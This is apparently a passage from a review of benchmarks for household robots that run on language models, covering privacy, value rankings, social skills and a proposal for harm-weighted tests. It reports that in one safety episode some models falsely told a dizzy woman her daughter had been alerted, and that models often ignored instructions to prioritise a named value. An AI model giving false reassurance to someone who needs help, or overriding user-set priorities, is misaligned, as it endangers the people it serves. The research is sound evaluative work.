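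The models did not necessarily perceive everything and then choose badly. They still had to interpret the pictures, and "muffled conversation" doesn't establish who is talking or whether he would mind an interruption. To test the choice separately, researchers would have to tell the model that the resident is on a private call. If the model still spoke to him, the failure could not be explained by perception.

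### Telling a model what to put first

Even a model that perceives a scene correctly has to choose which value to put first. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, generated 8,707 household scenes in which reasonable people could disagree about what a robot should do. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. Each scene has a picture, some background and several possible actions, each labelled with the value it puts first. The researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. Most were small, and none was a leading general-purpose model.

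They turned the choices into a score for each value with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives value i a weight w_i such that:

P(i chosen over j) = w_i ÷ (w_i + w_j)

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, a model would choose safety over privacy 75% of the time. Safety and fitting in with people's routines scored high for most models, and privacy scored low. The scenes have no right answers, so this ranking isn't a mistake in itself, but a designer who installs such a model has chosen a ranking of values, perhaps without knowing it.

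That ranking was hard to change. When Han and colleagues told the models to put a particular value first, the models chose a fitting action 65% to 80% of the time if they already favored that value, but only 13% to 25% of the time if it conflicted with their default. Guessing would have given about 20%. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it followed the instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

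The researchers then trained one of the smallest models on part of the collection. Its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen, so even a small model can learn to follow them. But those scenes came from the same generator as its training data, so the model may do less well in a real home.

A robot would have to run on a small model like these to keep bedroom pictures from leaving the house. Such a robot may not change its behavior when a resident tells it that her privacy comes first. Storing her preference as a number or a rule that ordinary software enforces seems safer.

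Leading models adapted much better to concrete rules. *LUDIUS* took 11 episodes set during a Korean family's New Year celebration and reversed the household's rules, so that the robot should serve children before elders, for example. In 56 of the 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. This doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' results, because they tested weaker models and "put privacy first" is harder to follow than "serve the children first". Together, the results favor giving a robot a specific instruction, such as "don't enter the guest room", over a general appeal to privacy.

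### Six simulated weeks at home

Most of the tests above end when the model picks an action from a list. In *LUDIUS*, the robot has to carry its choice through. It moves around a simulated house, speaks, knocks, fetches things and looks up what people told it earlier in the week, while another language model plays the residents. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks. They cover 15 social skills, with special weeks for safety, for specific household norms, and for situations that involve several people. A separate judge also assessed whether the robot was attempting a suitable response, even if it failed to carry it out:

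| Model | Episodes passed | Attempted a suitable response | Passed with several people involved | Passed on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 89% | 77% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 89% | 71% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3% | 79% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 53% | 13% | 22% |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-4o by 59 points on episodes passed but by only 36 on suitable attempts. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the resident heard nothing. So some of the improvement since GPT-4o is in operating a robot rather than in social judgement.

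The weakest skills were keeping track of what each person knows and believes, judging what to tell whom, and settling conflicts between people. Averaged across the best model from each provider, pass rates for these three skills were between 63% and 68%, compared with 87% for remembering people's preferences and habits. The models were therefore better at recalling what someone had said than at working out who else knew it. A robot with this weakness might remember that an open door means "come in" in this house but forget that a guest doesn't know the rule.

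In the safety episodes, the most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without getting help from responsible adults at home. One episode shows that trying to alert them isn't enough. Nadia, who uses a wheelchair, feels shaky and dizzy and asks for something sweet, while her daughter Claire is in her bedroom. In eight runs that the researchers compare, every model brought Nadia an apple. Four went to Claire and told her, and she came. The other four, including GPT-6 Astra, called out from the kitchen or living room, where Claire couldn't hear them. Two of these then told Nadia that Claire knew. A robot that alerts someone should check that the person got the message, particularly before it reassures whoever needs help.

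### Why the scores do not form a trend

Someone who lined up the best scores of 59% in October 2025, 65% in May 2026 and 83.5% in November 2026 might see steady progress. But the tests measure different things:

| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAPrivacy, changing surroundings | Text | Choosing the best of three actions | 59% |
| ImmersedPrivacy, changing surroundings | Pictures, with sound or a description of it | Choosing the action people rated highest | 65% |
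| RobotValues, conflicting instructions | A picture and text | Choosing an action that fits the value named | 25% |
| *LUDIUS* | A simulated home, tools and memory | Completing an episode | 83.5% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 18% on EAPrivacy and 39% on ImmersedPrivacy, two tests that share the same human ratings. This 21-point difference between tests is far larger than the 6 points between the two best scores.

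The software around a model matters as much as the model itself. On the three general household weeks of LUDIUS, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions. Comparisons are more reliable when models are tested on the same benchmark with the same set-up, and in those comparisons the newer models are clearly ahead. But these results don't give an error rate for a real home, where people don't follow a script.

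### Clear states and graded evidence

The most important limit of these tests is that they largely make the person's state clear on purpose, while a robot outside a half-open bedroom door has much less evidence to go on. Benchmarks need right answers, which are easier to defend when the evidence points one way. In the LUDIUS episodes about reading emotions, the person is always clearly positive or clearly negative. In ImmersedPrivacy, the remembered requests for secrecy are unambiguous by design.

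Each benchmark does include some doubt, but seldom about a person's state:

- EAPrivacy has scenarios with a cry for help and erratic silhouettes behind a neighbour's window. This could be a violent quarrel or a rehearsal, but the scoring treats intervening as right, and the strength of the evidence never varies. Every model chose correctly at least 89% of the time.
- ImmersedPrivacy lets a model ask for closer pictures in its object test. This rewards models that know when they need more evidence. But the prompt says that asking is always safe, which isn't true when the closer picture shows someone undressed.
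- RobotValues includes scenes where a person's wishes are unclear. In one, a woman pauses over keepsakes in a box that the robot is supposed to clear away. No choice counts as wrong, so the test can't show whether a model handles the doubt well.
- LUDIUS comes closest. Some instructions have several meanings, and the robot has to ask or try something it can undo. In other episodes something unexpected happens, such as glass breaking, and the robot should check on people. But it scores each episode as passed or failed, however much harm the mistake would do.

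None of the four varies the evidence about a person's state step by step and scores the choices by their harm. The laundry example shows how a test could do this. Researchers would render the same bedroom many times, changing only how much the robot can see through the door. They would also fix how often each view occurs when the person is free and when they should not be disturbed, so that the right probability is known. Over 1,000 visits, 200 of them to someone who should not be disturbed, the views might be:

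| View through the door | Person free | Not to be disturbed | Chance of disturbing someone | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting up and turning pages | 399 | 1 | 0.25% | Enter |
| Only a moving arm visible | 190 | 10 | 5% | Knock |
| Only a still arm visible | 160 | 40 | 20% | Wait |
| Lying still, face hidden | 51 | 149 | 74.5% | Wait |

With the harms used earlier (50 for an intrusion, 1 for a needless wait, and 0.3 or 5 for a knock), choosing the best action on all 1,000 visits leads to a total harm of 368. Two models that go wrong only when they see the moving arm, one by entering and the other by waiting, would both choose the best action on 800 visits, so a pass-or-fail test would give each of them 80%. But the first would cause a total harm of 761 and the second 451.

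The researchers should ask for the model's probability as well as its action. If the model gives 1% for the moving arm, it has misread the evidence or is badly calibrated, whereas entering despite an estimate of 5% is a bad decision. The researchers could then supply the right probability and see whether the choice improves.

They could also change the harms and keep the pictures the same. If the person in the room would find an intrusion ten times as bad, the best action in the first row changes from entering to knocking. A model that still enters isn't taking the harm into account. If a model enters when it sees a still arm but waits when it sees someone sitting up reading, it ranks the views in the wrong order, and changing the threshold for entering won't correct that.

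The hard part is making the frequencies realistic. In a simulator, researchers can decide that on 20% of visits a still arm belongs to someone who should not be disturbed. Observing people in real bedrooms could show how often that is true, but it would cause the same harms that a careful robot tries to avoid. Researchers could instead ask residents to keep a diary of when they would have minded a visit, and match the entries with readings from a coarse sensor that doesn't show what the residents are wearing.
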